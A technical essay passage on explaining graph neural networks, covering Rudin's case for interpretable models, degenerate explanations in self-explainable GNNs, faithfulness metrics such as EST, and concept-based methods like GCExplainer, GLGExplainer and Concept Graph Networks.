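Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. Even an explanation that makes all the same predictions could use different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age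 and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

This reasoning applies to a second model that imitates the first on all inputs. A subgraph from GNNExplainer concerns a single prediction, and it can be incomplete without being wrong. The statement "the network still predicts this label without these edges" can be exactly true of a very complicated network, and one run is enough to check it. Rudin replies that omissions can make an explanation useless. In one example, an image classifier's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were nearly identical because they showed which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. A highlighted subgraph also leaves out how the network used it. Still, the premise is too strong for explanations of single predictions, where one can measure the size of the error, as Wang and colleagues did.

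The training loss of an ordinary GNN depends only on its predictions, so nothing steers the network towards computations that a chemist would recognise. Interpretable models in Rudin's sense are trained under constraints on their form, such as a limit on the number of rules.

It is hard to decide what to reward when training a network to explain itself. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that even the models people describe this way need explanations. Rudin accepts that no single definition can work and leaves each field to set its own. Setting one takes domain experts, and the resulting optimisation problems are often hard to solve. Rudin considers a flawed model worse than this extra work when the stakes are high. For graphs, designers usually treat a small explanation as an understandable one. Size is easy to put into a loss function,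 but a small explanation isn't necessarily true.

**High-stakes decisions require knowing a model's actual reasons.** A judge has to combine a risk score with facts that the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If each input has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, and a defendant has little chance of tracing its effect on the score.

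The main objection is that outcomes matter more than explanations. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. It also holds that intrinsically explainable algorithms can't adequately model many real problems.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, or at least not a necessity. A list of three rules using age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. However, both datasets are tables of meaningful features, unlike a molecule described by its atoms and bonds.

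The evidence for graphs is mixed. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues) reports that three self-explainable GNNs were between 76% and 81% accurate on Mutagenicity. Ordinary networks in other papers ranged from 76% to 87%, though differences in set-up make this a rough comparison. On images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the self-explainable network GSAT reached 95% but another, DIR, averaged 42%, so some designs evidently lose a great deal of accuracy on some tasks.

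*Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* favours interpretable models, but lists the massive existing investment in black boxes among the reasons why post-hoc explanation persists. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Neither rule would help someone who has to review a decision that an old network has already made. An interpretable replacement would explain only its own decisions, so the reviewer would still need post-hoc methods.

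### An extractor followed by a classifier

Self-explainable GNNs try to satisfy Rudin's demand by putting the explanation inside the computation. The network is a composition of two parts:

$$f(G)=g(e(G)).$$

The extractor $e$ is a GNN that reads the whole graph and gives each node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring parts form a subgraph $R=e(G)$. The classifier $g$, usually another GNN, then predicts the label from $R$.

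Training fits both parts together. The loss penalises wrong predictions and usually also large or uncertain explanations. SMGNN, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the share of the graph it selects. GSAT penalises scores that depart from an uninformative baseline. DIR has no such penalty and instead keeps a fixed fraction of the graph.

GNNExplainer estimates which part of the graph mattered, whereas this design makes its prediction from the part it selects. If the extractor selects a nitro group, the classifier must have based its answer on that group. But the extractor takes the whole molecule as input, and the design doesn't explain why it selected that group.

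### How the extractor can signal the label

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues use an artificial task to show what can go wrong. Each graph contains varying numbers of red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node, both unconnected. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so they carry no information about the label.

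The following network nevertheless solves the task perfectly:

| Colours in the graph | Extractor selects | Classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More blue than red | Violet node | 1 |
| At least as many red as blue | Green node | 0 |

Given a graph with 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, the extractor counts the colours and passes on the violet node. The classifier has learned that violet means 1. A user who sees only the violet node would conclude that it made the graph positive, but every negative graph has a violet node too. The extractor did the counting, and the explanation doesn't show it. Swapping the roles of green and violet gives another perfectly accurate network, with the opposite explanation for every graph.

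The paper calls such explanations degenerate and proves that training can favour them. Let $\varphi(G)$ be the true label of a graph. Let an anchor set contain one node $z_y$ for each label $y$, with all of these nodes present in every graph. Assume that the extractor gives only extreme scores and always selects something. The theorem states that the network with

$$e(G)=z_{\varphi(G)},\qquad g(z_y)=y$$

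achieves the lowest possible expected loss for five designs, including GSAT and SMGNN.

For SMGNN, the reason lies in the training loss. The network makes no mistakes, so its classification loss is zero. Its scores are all 0 or 1, so the penalty on uncertainty is also zero. That leaves only the size penalty, $\lambda|R|/|V|$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength, and this is lowest for a single node, the smallest explanation allowed. In the graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, the penalty is $\lambda/102$ for the violet node and 41 times as large for an explanation with 41 blue nodes, the fewest that guarantee a blue majority.

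Real datasets rarely contain a suitable node in every graph, so a second theorem relaxes this condition. It allows the irrelevant subgraphs to differ between graphs, as long as the extractor can reserve some of them for each label. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, selecting them gives a loss at least as low as selecting the true explanation. In slides from May 2026, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues say their insights also apply to graph transformers and graph foundation models.

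Both theorems prove that degenerate solutions exist, but not how often training will find one. To check that networks could learn such solutions, the researchers first deliberately trained them to display irrelevant nodes. The networks learned to do this with little effect on accuracy. On the Mutagenicity dataset, which the paper calls MUTAG, GSAT was 79.6% accurate when it displayed irrelevant explanations and 80.6% after ordinary training.

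### Which tests reject these explanations

The deliberately trained networks also provide a good test of faithfulness metrics, because the right verdict on their explanations is known. An auditor who knew the truth would reject all of them. For each explanation, the researchers allowed a metric 50 alterations of the graph. A sufficiency metric rejected the explanation if any alteration outside it changed the prediction or made it highly uncertain. These are the percentages rejected for GSAT:

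| Metric | Coloured graphs | Digits | Mutagenicity | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− (erase the rest) | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Fid+ (erase the explanation) | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| RFid− (delete edges from the rest) | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Suf (swap the rest with another graph's) | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| CF (alter the relevance scores) | 50 | 95 | 68 | 37 |
| EST | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

The coloured graphs show why the older metrics fail. RFid− deletes only edges, which doesn't change how many nodes of each colour there are. Suf takes its replacement from a graph with the same label, so the majority colour usually stays the same. Erasing the green or violet node changes the prediction, because the classifier does depend on that node, so Fid+ rates the explanation as necessary. Fid− also fails for green explanations. With only the green node left, there are zero red and zero blue nodes,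 which counts as "at least as many red", and the extractor selects green again. A green explanation would therefore pass both the sufficiency test (Fid−) and the necessity test (Fid+).

EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, keeps the explanation and tries many versions of everything else:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\,g(e(G'))\big).$$

$G'$ is any part of the graph that contains the explanation, and $d$ measures the change in the prediction. In practice, EST keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same with the remaining edges. It reports the largest change it finds. Most metrics instead report the average change, which can be small even when a few alterations change the prediction a lot.

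EST still rejected only about half of the explanations on the coloured graphs because it samples the possible $G'$ instead of checking them all. In the graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, if each node survives with probability one half, blue loses its majority in about 2.8% of samples, so 50 samples have a 76% chance of including at least one reversal. With 70 blue and 30 red, the chance per sample falls to about 0.004%, and even 1,000 samples would have only a 4% chance of including one. Consistent with this, when the researchers raised the number of samples for GSAT, the rejection rate kept rising, but only to about 65%. Checking every possible $G'$ would expose explanations like the green and violet nodes, but it would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

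A metric that rejected everything would get 100% on this benchmark, so as a control, the researchers trained networks to display explanations that contained all the relevant information, such as every blue node in a positive graph. EST rejected 1% of GSAT's explanations on the coloured graphs and 5% on the digits. Suf rejected 78% and 35% respectively, so some of its success in the table above comes from rejecting too much.

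Mutagenicity had no such control, since nobody knows all the relevant information in that dataset. Like other metrics that delete atoms, EST may also be affected by how unusual the altered molecules are. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject a good explanation than accept a bad one. Both problems make EST's 94% on Mutagenicity less informative than its results on the digits. EST also tests only sufficiency, so an adequate explanation still passes when irrelevant nodes are added to it.

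### Failures that nobody asked for

The researchers then trained the same designs in the normal way, with no instruction about what to display, but with settings that encouraged small explanations. Degenerate explanations appeared in several cases:

- On the coloured graphs, one DIR network selected the violet node for negative graphs and usually a single blue node for positive ones. DIR was 98% accurate on this task while keeping only 1% of the nodes.
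- On the digits, SMGNN highlighted background pixels. It was 87% accurate, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations.
- On sentences from film reviews, DIR marked the comma and full stop in negative reviews and often words such as "and" or "of" in positive ones. The researchers had added one comma and one full stop to every sentence, so these could not reveal the sentiment.

On Mutagenicity, GSAT and SMGNN highlighted individual atoms rather than functional groups, and EST rejected 65% of GSAT's explanations and 75% of SMGNN's. The researchers admit that these explanations are hard to judge by eye.

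Other networks did well. GSAT highlighted whole digits along with some background, and EST rejected 2% of its explanations. SMGNN picked out emotional words in the reviews, and EST rejected 4% of its explanations. EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations on the reviews, but only because GSAT highlighted the entire sentence every time.

The pressure for small explanations accounts for part of this pattern. DIR normally kept 50% of each coloured graph, and the researchers cut that to 1%. But GSAT used its ordinary settings on Mutagenicity, so this pressure does not account for all of it. A user can't tell from a network's design or accuracy whether a particular training run has produced a degenerate extractor.

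### Small explanations that are not degenerate

A classifier that could label any graph correctly by itself would not be able to treat violet as a code for 1, because a violet node alone does not have a blue majority. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues assumed such a classifier in their 2025 paper *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. They proved that for GSAT and several similar designs, a perfectly accurate network with all-or-nothing scores reaches its lowest loss exactly when it outputs minimal explanations. A minimal explanation is the smallest subgraph that, when given to the network alone, gets the same label as the full graph.

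Even minimal explanations can have zero faithfulness. For the classifier that answers "yes" to any graph with an edge, a single edge is a minimal explanation. But if the graph has other edges, that edge's necessity is zero, and so is its combined faithfulness score. Training would therefore lead the network towards an explanation with the worst possible score.

Minimal explanations can also fail to distinguish between classifiers. In any graph that satisfies both the "at least one edge" rule and the rule "every node has at least one edge", the minimal explanations for both are the single edges. A user could collect explanations for every such graph and never learn which rule the network follows. Explanations of negative predictions can be just as uninformative. If a graph has three nodes and only two are connected, the second rule gives "no" because the third node is isolated. Yet each of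 the three nodes is an equally good minimal explanation, since any node is isolated when the network receives it alone.

Explanations improve when the label depends on whether a motif is present. A star or a nitro group is still there whatever surrounds it, so the smallest subgraph containing the motif keeps its label when extended to any larger part of the same graph. EST checks for this property. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues take this as support for using self-explainable GNNs on motif tasks. A second copy of the motif would still reduce the necessity of the first to zero. According to the published abstract, the group's combined network, which adds a simple linear model for other tasks, performed on par with or better than widely used self-explainable GNNs.

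### Asking the network to explain its own explanation

If a subgraph contains everything the network needed, giving it back to the network should produce the same subgraph, but it often doesn't. On the second pass, the extractor may drop edges it selected before or add new ones. Earlier work had found this problem in all representative self-explainable designs, and *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied it further.

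Message passing is the direct cause. The extractor scores an edge using the embeddings of the nodes at its ends, and these depend on their neighbours. Once the first explanation has down-weighted or removed the surrounding edges, the nodes receive different messages, so the scores change.

In the tests on artificial graphs with planted motifs, the motif edges kept their scores while the scores of some other edges shifted. Tai and colleagues suggest that networks learn stable high scores for some edges and stable low scores for others, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. As the pressure for small explanations increased, even the motif edges eventually became highly sensitive to their surroundings, and SMGNN's accuracy fell from around 95–97% to 81% at the strongest setting.

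The proposed correction lowers the score of any edge that changes between passes:

$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\,|m_1-m_2|)\,m_1\big).$$

The two scores are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $\eta$ controls the strength of the correction. With $\eta=1$, an edge whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.4. An edge that stays at 0.6 keeps its score and now ranks above the first edge. The correction needs no retraining and adds about 4–6% to the computation. Tai and colleagues report better explanations across several designs and datasets.

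However, consistency is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. In the coloured-graph example, the green node passes the test because the extractor selects it again when given that node alone. The violet node fails because a graph with no red or blue nodes counts as negative. A self-consistency check would therefore catch the degenerate explanations of only one of the two classes.

### What the design guarantees

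In the composition $g(e(G))$, the classifier's prediction depends only on the selected subgraph, as long as no information from outside that subgraph reaches the classifier. This is true even of the network that displays violet nodes, since its classifier does predict 1 because it received a violet node. The design places no such limit on the extractor, which can use the whole graph to select what to pass on. To find out why the extractor selected a violet node, the user would have to explain an ordinary GNN after training, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

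Rudin's three-rule list has no hidden step of this kind, because a reader can follow the calculation from the inputs to the answer. Her argument supports models that are readable throughout, so it extends to a self-explainable GNN only if the extractor is readable too. Concept Graph Networks use an ordinary GNN as the extractor and convert its embeddings into concepts before making a prediction. A reader can inspect the final step but not the message passing that assigns nodes to concepts.

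## Finding concepts in the last layer of a trained network

Later work on concepts often uses GCExplainer as a baseline. This post-hoc method groups last-layer embeddings, and how much the groups explain depends on how researchers define and score concepts.

### What counts as a concept

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) states that a precise definition of a concept "is not easy" and instead lists three desirable properties. Each example of a concept should be meaningful on its own. Examples of one concept should resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also matter to the prediction.

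In GCExplainer, the grouping at least has an exact definition. Let $h_v$ be the last-layer embedding of node $v$, and let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ be $k$ points among the embeddings, called centres. Concept $j$ is the set of nodes whose embeddings are closer to centre $j$ than to any other centre:

$$C_j=\{v:\ \|h_v-\mu_j\|<\|h_v-\mu_l\|\ \text{ for all } l\neq j\}.$$

A person then has to recognise a pattern in the group and name it. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2023), in *GCI*, made this step testable by treating a name as a function that returns true or false for any graph. If the name is "contains a square" and 45 of a concept's 50 examples contain a square, the name scores 0.9. But a vague name such as "contains an edge" would score close to 1 for almost any concept.

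Concepts are different from motifs, input features and classes. A motif is a shape in the input graph and exists before training. One motif can give rise to several concepts. Magister and colleagues expected to find eight for the house motif in BA-Shapes, depending on whether the node is at the top, middle or bottom of the house and on where an edge joins the house to the base graph. Their method recovered at most five of the eight from any one layer.

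Concepts also differ from input features: the nodes in BA-Shapes have identical features but fall into different concepts because their surroundings differ.

A class can be split into several concepts, but one concept can also include examples from more than one class. In BA-Community, one concept contained both top and bottom nodes of houses. In Mutagenicity, one concept contained ring-shaped subgraphs from both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules.

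### From embeddings to named patterns

GCExplainer adapts ACE, a method Ghorbani and colleagues built for images. ACE cuts photographs of one class into segments of several sizes, runs the segments through the classifier and clusters their activations. It then estimates how much each cluster matters to the class. The important concepts for police vans included the tyre and the police logo, and for basketball the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball.

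A GNN already has an embedding for every node, so GCExplainer needs no segments. It has four steps:

1. Run the data through the trained network and record every node's embedding after the last message-passing layer.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
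3. For each centre, take the five nodes with the nearest embeddings and draw each one together with all nodes within $n$ steps of it.
4. Let a person compare the five drawings and name what they have in common.

The user chooses $k$, the number of concepts, and $n$, the size of the drawings. On the path A–B–C with a 1 on every node, two layers of summing gave the values 5, 7 and 5. With $k=2$, the centres settle at 5 and 7, so the concepts are {A, C} and {B}. A person who sees the drawings might call these concepts "end of a path" and "middle of a path".

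Magister and colleagues tried two other clustering algorithms, agglomerative clustering and DBSCAN. These tended to group the nodes of a single house together, whereas k-means grouped corresponding nodes from different houses. Neither alternative recovered any of the eight expected concepts.

GCExplainer explains the label of a whole graph by counting how many of the graph's nodes belong to each concept. One molecule in the Mutagenicity dataset had 53 atoms, which fell into 6 of the 30 concepts. The researchers presented the most common concept, which covered 33 of the atoms, as the main explanation. It showed a row of carbon atoms with hydrogens attached.

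GCExplainer replaces ACE's separate importance score with frequency. This is a weakness, because a common concept isn't necessarily an important one. The network in question used max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each number in the embedding across all atoms, so 33 atoms with the same embedding contribute exactly as much as one. A single nitro group could have determined the prediction and still ranked near the bottom by frequency.

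### Why the last layer

One of the two main reasons Magister and colleagues give for clustering the last message-passing layer is an analogy with image classifiers, where distances between activations in the final layers match people's judgements of similarity fairly well. That evidence concerns photographs, and nobody in this work tested whether people judge subgraphs to be similar when their embeddings are close. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers before choosing one, since earlier layers were better at colours and textures and later ones at objects.

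The other reason is that later layers should represent nodes better and so give cleaner clusters. On BA-Shapes, the completeness score, which measures how well concepts predict the labels, was 0.612 for the first message-passing layer, 0.752 for the second and 0.964 for the third. Some of this rise is expected whatever the quality of the concepts, because the last layer feeds the classifier. Training pushes nodes with different labels apart in that layer, which raises a score based on labels. The score doesn't measure what the earlier layers contributed.

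They also considered the pooling layers, where each embedding represents a whole graph. A concept would then be a set of entire molecules or discussion threads, and the user would have to work out what these large graphs have in common.

### Completeness and purity

GCExplainer measures **completeness** as the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts each node's label from its concept. Suppose ten test nodes fall into three concepts. One contains four middle nodes, another contains three bottom nodes and a top node, and the last contains two nodes from the base graph. The tree has to give all nodes in a concept the same label. If it picks the most common label in each concept, it labels 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of the ten nodes correctly, so completeness is 0.9.

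**Purity** measures how alike a concept's drawings are. It uses graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes, such as adding or deleting a node or an edge, that turns one graph into another. Suppose the drawing nearest the centre is a house, the next is an identical house, and the third is a house with an extra node attached. The distances from the first drawing to the other two are 0 and 2 (one new node and one new edge), so purity is their average, 1. The name is somewhat confusing because the best score is 0.

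Edit distance takes a lot of computation, so Magister and colleagues compared only the three drawings nearest each centre and skipped drawings with more than 15 nodes. A purity score therefore describes a concept's most typical members, and two members near the edge of the cluster could look quite different. Others have avoided this computation by using different measures, such as concept conformity, which counts how many of a concept's subgraphs have a common shape.

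These were GCExplainer's results, with $k=30$ for BA-Community and the two real datasets and $k=10$ for the others:

| Dataset | Completeness | Network's accuracy | Average purity | Worst purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.990 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
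| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 | 7.0 | 14.5 |
| Reddit-Binary | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.4 | 14.0 |

An appendix to the paper swaps two accuracies, giving 0.952 for BA-Community and 0.990 for BA-Grid. The abstract gives an average completeness of 0.753, but these seven scores average 0.891.

### How concepts can be more accurate than the network

Completeness exceeds the network's accuracy on four of the seven datasets. Magister and colleagues take scores close to the network's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent its reasoning well. But according to the appendix, the researchers trained the tree on the datasets' class labels, so the score measures how well the concepts predict the correct class. To measure how well the concepts reproduce the network's decisions, including its mistakes, they would have had to train the tree on the network's output.

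On BA-Grid, the concepts got a perfect completeness score because the tree labelled every test node correctly, while the network was wrong about 4.8% of nodes (or 1%, according to the appendix). If both figures cover the same nodes, the tree disagreed with the network on every one of the network's mistakes, so the concepts, as the tree used them, did not fully reproduce the network's behaviour. This can happen because the tree learns its own rule for assigning labels. If the network mislabels a small group of nodes with similar embeddings, the tree can give that group the correct label.

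The excess on BA-Shapes means little. The test set has about 140 nodes, so the gap between 0.964 and 0.956 amounts to one node.

On Reddit-Binary, the gap between completeness and the network's accuracy is nearly seven points, but the two are probably averages over different units. Magister and Liò point out that GCExplainer's evaluation predicts a graph's label from the concept of a single node. Completeness is then an average over users, while the network's accuracy is an average over threads, so long threads weigh more in completeness. For example, suppose nine threads have 100 users each and one has 10. A classifier that is wrong only about the small thread is 90% accurate by threads and 98.9% accurate by users.

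The same mismatch can make the concepts found for Mutagenicity look worse than they are. The concept assigned to one carbon atom gives little information about a molecule of 50 atoms, however good the concepts are. Magister and colleagues read the score of 0.713 as a sign that some concepts were missing and that $k$ should be higher. They may be right, but the score could also be low because it is based on one atom at a time.

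Magister and Liò instead count how many of each graph's nodes belong to each concept, and train the tree on those counts. They use counts rather than just recording which concepts are present because some labels depend on how often a pattern occurs. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) likewise reports completeness separately for nodes and for whole graphs. Scores from 2021 and 2026 for the same molecules are therefore not comparable.

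That explanation doesn't apply to BA-Community, because its labels belong to nodes. Magister and colleagues attribute its low score of 0.678 to the two base graphs, whose nodes they believe dominate the concepts. But the dataset has 600 base nodes and 800 house nodes, so the number of base nodes alone doesn't explain the score. The network's own classifier, a single linear layer, was at least 95% accurate using the same embeddings, so the clustering lost information that the embeddings contained. K-means mostly follows large differences between embeddings, whereas a linear layer can use a small difference if it separates two classes.

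The original definition of completeness stays closer to the network. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined it as

$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g P\big[y=\arg\max h(g(c(x)))\big]-a_r}{P\big[y=\arg\max f(x)\big]-a_r}.$$

Here $c(x)$ holds the concept scores for input $x$, $f$ is the full network, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The function $g$ maps concept scores back to activations, and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a prediction. Yeh and colleagues reuse the network's own later layers, which limits how far the score can depend on a rule the network never learned. They also rescale the score so that random guessing gets 0 and matching the network's accuracy gets 1.

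Their target is still the true label, but the rescaling alone makes a large difference. Mutagenicity has two classes, so guessing is right half the time, and 0.713 becomes (0.713 − 0.5)/(0.869 − 0.5) = 0.58.

A concept can also be present in the embeddings without affecting the predictions. Kazhdan and colleagues made 1,000 graphs, half blue and half red, and labelled them by colour. They added a purple node to 15% of the graphs in each class and a square to 15%, so neither feature was related to the label. The trained network was 99% accurate. GCExplainer, set to find four concepts, found all four, and more than 70% of the examples in each matched the intended description. A reader of the list could easily conclude that the network classifies graphs partly by their squares.

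### What the user's settings reveal and hide

Magister and colleagues call their method "human-in-the-loop" because the user has to choose $k$ and $n$. For BA-Shapes, they compared nine combinations:

| $k$ | Completeness | Purity, $n=1$ | Purity, $n=2$ | Purity, $n=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

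Completeness depends only on $k$, because the groups are formed before they are drawn. Five concepts are too few here, since nodes with different roles end up in the same group. Going from 10 to 15 concepts changes the completeness score by the equivalent of about one test node and gives the user five more sets of drawings to read. The paper uses $k=10$ and $n=2$.

Choosing by purity would have led to a different choice. Among drawings with $n=2$, the purest concepts come from $k=5$, which has the lowest completeness. The best purity score in the table is a perfect 0.000, at $k=15$ and $n=3$, but according to the paper, three-step drawings are harder to interpret because they include so much of the base graph.

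The 15-node limit is a likely reason for that perfect score. Three steps from a house node often reach a highly connected node in the base graph and its many neighbours, and the calculation skips drawings that large. But if a house joins the base graph at a bottom corner, three steps from its top node reach only the house and one base node, unless a random edge adds others. Small drawings like these are nearly identical, so an average over the few concepts that remain can easily be zero.

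Skipping also affects the other scores. Each concept's purity is the average of two whole numbers, so an average over ten concepts must be a multiple of 0.05. The 3.375 reported for $k=10$ and $n=2$ is not, so at least one of the ten concepts has no score. The authors acknowledge that their averages cover different numbers of concepts and advise giving more weight to completeness. In their 2022 paper, they set the size limit between 10 and 13 nodes and reported only the purest concept for each dataset, so a near-zero purity there doesn't show how pure a typical concept is.

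The choice of $n$ has a more basic effect on what the user believes. A house spans only two steps, so a drawing with $n=2$ always contains all of it, whichever house node is at the centre. Even a random selection of house nodes would produce five drawings of houses. The drawings would look the same if the network had used only part of the house, yet Magister and colleagues count the house's appearance as a successful discovery. The clustering does show that the network separates, for example, top nodes from bottom nodes.

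A similar problem affects their comparison with GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles. GNNExplainer highlighted about half of a six-node cycle, while the concept drawings with $n=3$ showed all of it. The authors consider the full cycle more intuitive, though they accept that GNNExplainer's output is more closely tied to the network's computation. Every node in a six-node cycle is within three steps of all the others, so drawings with $n=3$ will always show the whole cycle.

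Drawings can also show too little. The BA-Community network had six message-passing layers, so an embedding could depend on nodes six steps away, but the drawings stop at two. The researchers chose two because they knew that the motif was a house. Users with real data don't know the motif in advance. For Reddit-Binary, completeness barely changed between $k=20$ and $k=40$, and purity was best at $n=1$, but the researchers preferred $n=2$ because one-step drawings were too simple to distinguish experts answering questions from users reacting to a topic.

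In these experiments, the researchers served as the humans in the loop, and they knew which patterns to look for. Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE more strictly by asking 30 participants to find the odd one out among six images. With ACE's concepts, participants succeeded 99% of the time. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. GCExplainer's concepts for molecules might do worse, since only one of the Mutagenicity drawings selected for display contained a nitro group.

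### Joining concepts into rules

A list of concepts doesn't show how the network combines them. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, addressed this with GLGExplainer, another post-hoc method. It first uses PGExplainer to find the important subgraph in each input graph, then splits that subgraph into connected pieces. A second GNN embeds the pieces and assigns each one to the nearest of a few learned prototypes, which serve as the concepts. A small logic network then learns to predict the original network's output from the concepts present in each graph, and the researchers extract a logic formula from it. These concepts are groups of explanations, so they depend on how good PGExplainer's subgraphs are and on which pieces the second GNN embeds close together.

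GLGExplainer fits its formulas to the network's output, so it can expose the network's mistakes. In one artificial dataset, graphs with exactly two of three motifs belonged to class 1, and graphs with none, one or all three belonged to class 0. The network misclassified every training graph that had all three. The extracted formula also put those graphs in class 1, matching the network's rule instead of the correct one. These errors would have lowered the concepts' result on a completeness score based on true labels.

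For Mutagenicity, the formula was that a molecule is mutagenic if it contains NO₂. It agreed with the true labels on 79% of test molecules, and the logic network behind it agreed with the original network's predictions on 81%, leaving about a fifth of those predictions unexplained. The two concepts were "NO₂" and "others". Both had perfect purity, which in this paper means the share of a concept's pieces that have its most common label. The score for "others" means less, because every piece that matched no known motif received that label.

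*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) raises a further objection to rule-based methods of this kind. Researchers measure a rule's agreement with the network using the concepts' internal representations, but users see subgraphs chosen to represent those concepts. The subgraphs can therefore be badly wrong without lowering the measured agreement. GraphTrail, a later method, reached 66% agreement on the Mutagenicity dataset, yet none of the subgraphs it displayed was a chemically valid molecule fragment or occurred in the dataset. GLGExplainer avoids this failure because it displays pieces of real input graphs, though one piece may still represent its group poorly.

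Geng and colleagues instead apply each rule to the subgraphs that users see and count how often the result matches the network's prediction. Their method ties every concept to both an exact neighbourhood shape and last-layer embeddings. It beat earlier methods on this measure by more than 20% on average.

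## Networks that make their predictions from concepts

A Concept Graph Network makes its predictions from concepts. GLGExplainer and LogicXGNN instead fit rules to a network that has finished training, so that network's predictions never depend on the rules. To build a Concept Graph Network, Magister and colleagues add a layer after the last message-passing step that turns each node's embedding into a short code, and a classifier predicts the label from these codes. They first called this layer the Concept Encoder Module and renamed it the Concept Distillation Module in the published version, *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023). *Algorithmic Concept-Based Explainable Reasoning* had already introduced GNNs with a concept bottleneck, for networks that learn classical graph algorithms.

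### From an embedding to a code

Let $h_{iu}$ be entry $u$ of node $i$'s last embedding, which has $m$ entries. The layer computes

$$\tilde q_{iu}=\frac{e^{h_{iu}}}{\sum_{v=1}^{m}e^{h_{iv}}},\qquad q_{iu}=\frac{\tilde q_{iu}}{\max \tilde q+\epsilon},\qquad r_{iu}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q_{iu}\ge 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first step, softmax, makes all entries positive and has them add up to 1. The second divides by the largest value, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The third turns the result into a code of zeros and ones. Two nodes belong to the same concept if their codes match exactly.

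The paper's example has two nodes with embeddings [−1.2, 2.3] and [2.2, 1.8]. It applies the threshold straight to the softmax values and omits the division. The table adds the division, in two versions:

| | Node a | Node b |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | [−1.2, 2.3] | [2.2, 1.8] |
| Softmax | [0.029, 0.971] | [0.599, 0.401] |
| Code without division | [0, 1] | [1, 0] |
| Divided by the node's own largest value | [0.030, 1.000] | [1.000, 0.670] |
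| Resulting code | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Each entry divided by its largest value across nodes | [0.049, 1.000] | [1.000, 0.413] |
| Resulting code | [0, 1] | [1, 0] |

Without the division, a code like [1, 1] is almost impossible, because softmax values add up to 1 and two of them can reach 0.5 only in an exact tie. Apart from such ties, a node with ten entries would have only 11 possible codes, ten with a single 1 and one with all zeros. Magister and colleagues say their method can represent up to $2^m$ concepts, or 1,024 for ten entries, which is possible only with the division.

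If each node uses its own largest value, an entry becomes 1 whenever its embedding value is within about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) of the node's highest. Node b's two values differ by only 0.4, so its code becomes [1, 1]. The formula in the paper instead takes the maximum over nodes, which preserves the codes in the example but makes a node's code depend on which other nodes the network processes with it. Without node a, node b would have the code [1, 1] with this formula too.

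The user chooses only $m$, which sets an upper limit on the number of codes, and training determines how many the network uses. For BA-Community, the researchers used 20 entries, which allows more than a million codes for a graph of 1,400 nodes. In GCExplainer, by contrast, the user fixes the number of concepts.

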